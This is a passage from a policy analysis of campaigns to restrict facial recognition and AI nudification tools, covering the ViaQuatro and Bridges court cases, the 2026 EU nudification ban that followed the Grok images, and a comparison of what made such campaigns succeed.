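In April 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, installed advertising screens with cameras that estimated the age, gender and emotions of passengers looking at them. The consumer group Idec sued that August, relying on consumer and privacy law because Brazil's data protection law was not yet in force. Within about three weeks a judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off. In its final judgment in 2021, the trial court forbade such analysis without passengers' consent and awarded 100,000 reais in damages. An appeals court raised the damages to 500,000 reais (about $100,000) in 2023.

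The ruling ended one company's use of one system. Since then, the city of São Paulo has built Smart Sampa, a police network with facial recognition and a planned 20,000 cameras. Police can usually defend such a system on public safety grounds, which the private advertiser could not do.

The British case began when a police van in Cardiff scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017. Police scanned him again a few months later at a protest outside an arms fair. He sued South Wales Police with help from the rights group Liberty, lost in 2019, and won on appeal in August 2020. The appeal judges found that officers had too much discretion, and that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data or checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

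Bridges had wanted the scanning to stop, but the judges did not accept that scanning him was disproportionate. Police could therefore comply by writing better rules, and South Wales Police resumed live scanning in 2022. British forces scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. A ruling about procedure can still protect people, and this one made South Wales Police test its software for bias.

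Both cases needed only a claimant and a lawyer, not a legislative majority. The injunction against ViaQuatro is also the fastest result among all these campaigns. But the winners could not choose the courts' reasoning, which determined whether the practice ended or resumed with better documentation.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could edit photographs to undress real women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced around three million sexualised images in eleven days.

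In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. The case made headlines across Europe, yet the final Act only required people to label such deepfakes.

By January 2026 the EU had a more convenient bill for a nudification ban, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier mainly to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties would otherwise apply from 2 August 2026, so anyone who wanted the delay needed the bill to pass before then. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and one of the bill's lead negotiators, pushed for it to include the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The amendment came into force on 27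 July, about seven months after the scandal, while the AI Act itself had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the two new points in Article 5(1). Point (ba) bans selling, supplying or using AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence.

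Further paragraphs limit both points. A developer breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system to make such material. Editing a picture without exposing more of the person's body is allowed.

The ban is therefore close to absolute for an app that exists to undress people. For a general image generator like Grok, it works more like ordinary risk management, because the developer can keep the product on the market by adding good enough safeguards. The distinction is sensible, but regulators will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as "reasonable".

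Campaigners also lost ground on police searches of recorded video, because the amendment that banned nudification apps delayed the rules for those searches. Both changes passed in a single vote.

Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together, the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Green members had commissioned the research. One day is too short to test enforcement, but site owners had known the date for four months.

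Fines may not deter small nudification sites much. Jarovsky explains that small companies face the lower of the Act's two maximum fines for prohibited practices, while large companies face the higher. A site that takes in €2 million a year would risk at most 7 percent of its turnover, or €140,000, and only if a regulator could find the owner. The Commission has instead asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading. Pressure on app stores and advertising networks could well matter more than fines, because small sites depend on those stores and networks for customers.

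Other countries mostly target the pictures and the people who share them. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. South Korea has punished people for possessing or watching sexual deepfakes since 2024. Britain's government promised in December 2025 to ban the tools as well. Several of these measures came before the EU law, so they look more like separate reactions to the same abuse than copies of it.

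In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 large nudification sites under existing consumer protection law. Within a year, about ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Case | Who was pressed | Trigger | Main tactics | Won | Conceded | Did it last? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city bans | City councils | Surveillance reform, then the 2020 protests | Local coalitions, tests of the software | About 23 bans by 2021 | Exemptions, searches by other forces | Mostly, but New Orleans and Virginia reversed theirs | Stalled after 2021 |
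| European biometric campaign | Commission and Parliament | Clearview, drafting of the AI Act | Petition, open letters, lobbying | Ban on live police use, four added prohibitions | Police exceptions, searches of recordings | Yes, with exceptions in use | All EU members |
| 2020 company halts | IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Protests after Floyd's death | Audits, staff and shareholder pressure | Halts on sales to US police | Sales abroad, federal agencies | Partly | Not to specialist suppliers |
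| Anthropic dispute | Anthropic, by the Pentagon | Demand for "any lawful use" | Refusal, publicity, lawsuits | Anthropic kept its limits | Lost military business | Still in court | Some similar terms in OpenAI's contract |
| ViaQuatro | Metro operator | Cameras in advertising screens | Consumer lawsuit | Ban without consent, damages | Use with consent | Yes | Little |
| Bridges | South Wales Police | Scans in Cardiff | Human rights lawsuit | Ruling that use was unlawful | Use under better rules | No, scanning resumed in 2022 | British forces expanded use |
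| Nudification ban | EU legislators | Grok images | Amendment to an urgent bill | Ban on tools in 27 countries | Delay to high-risk duties | Too early to tell | Parallel laws elsewhere |

Visible victims recur in these campaigns and seem to speed up prohibitions. A photograph of a wrongly arrested man or a schoolgirl's account is easier to understand than an error rate. But visible victims are not enough to secure a ban. Detroit kept its facial recognition software after several wrongful arrests, and the case of the schoolgirls targeted with deepfake nudes in Almendralejo, Spain, led to a labelling rule rather than a ban.

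The Grok case probably led to a nudification ban, when Almendralejo had not, because of the legislation under way at the time. In 2023 a ban would have been one more item in a crowded negotiation, whereas in 2026 legislators had an amendment that had to pass by August and had room for additions. San Francisco's ban was also part of a wider ordinance, and Reclaim Your Face could not have achieved much without the AI Act. The American moratorium bill has had no larger bill to join since 2020 and has never passed. Joining a larger bill also carries a risk, because opponents negotiate over the same text and can trade one group's red line for another's, as governments did in December 2023.

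Narrow demands did better than broad ones. A nudification app is easy to picture, while "biometric mass surveillance" covers everything from railway stations to phone company records. Narrow bans also attract less opposition, which may be the main reason they succeed. No government wanted to use nudification apps, so nobody asked for a national security exception. Police forces did want facial recognition, and they won exceptions in Brussels, a reversal in New Orleans and better rules in Cardiff.

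A campaign's success therefore seems to depend more on its opposition than on its tactics. Campaigners can't control who opposes a ban, but they can choose when to push for one. San Francisco banned facial recognition when its police did not depend on it, while New Orleans banned a tool that officers were already using and lost the ban within two years. This fits ARTICLE 19's advice to act before a government buys the technology.

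Campaigns for capability thresholds have hardly any of these advantages. The Global Call for AI Red Lines seeks protection from disasters that have not happened, so no victims can testify to a committee. Its strongest opponents are among the world's most powerful governments and companies. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could change that if a suitable bill or treaty text were ready when it happened, so preparing the text in advance may be the most useful thing such a campaign can do.

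### How much these cases can prove

This section covers only a handful of campaigns, included because people have written about them, and failed campaigns rarely get detailed coverage. The cases also overlap. Floyd's murder helped produce both the city bans and the company halts, and rights groups such as the ACLU worked on both, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The lack of failed campaigns in the evidence matters most, because successes alone can't show what helped campaigns win. Suppose 20 campaigns have won prohibitions and 16 of them, or 80 percent, had a visible victim. If 100 other campaigns lost and 80 of those also had a visible victim, the share is the same and victims made no difference. If only 20 of the losing campaigns had one, victims would look very important.

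A better study would cover every proposal to restrict facial recognition that reached an American city council, including those that failed. It would record in advance whether each involved a local victim, a broader bill and police who already used the software. There may be enough proposals to compare, although cities that propose bans are already unusual.

Even a few cases can disprove a universal rule. The Detroit case shows that a wrongful arrest doesn't guarantee a ban. Reclaim Your Face gathered less than a tenth of the signatures it needed and still helped to change the law, so a campaign can influence legislators without a mass petition.
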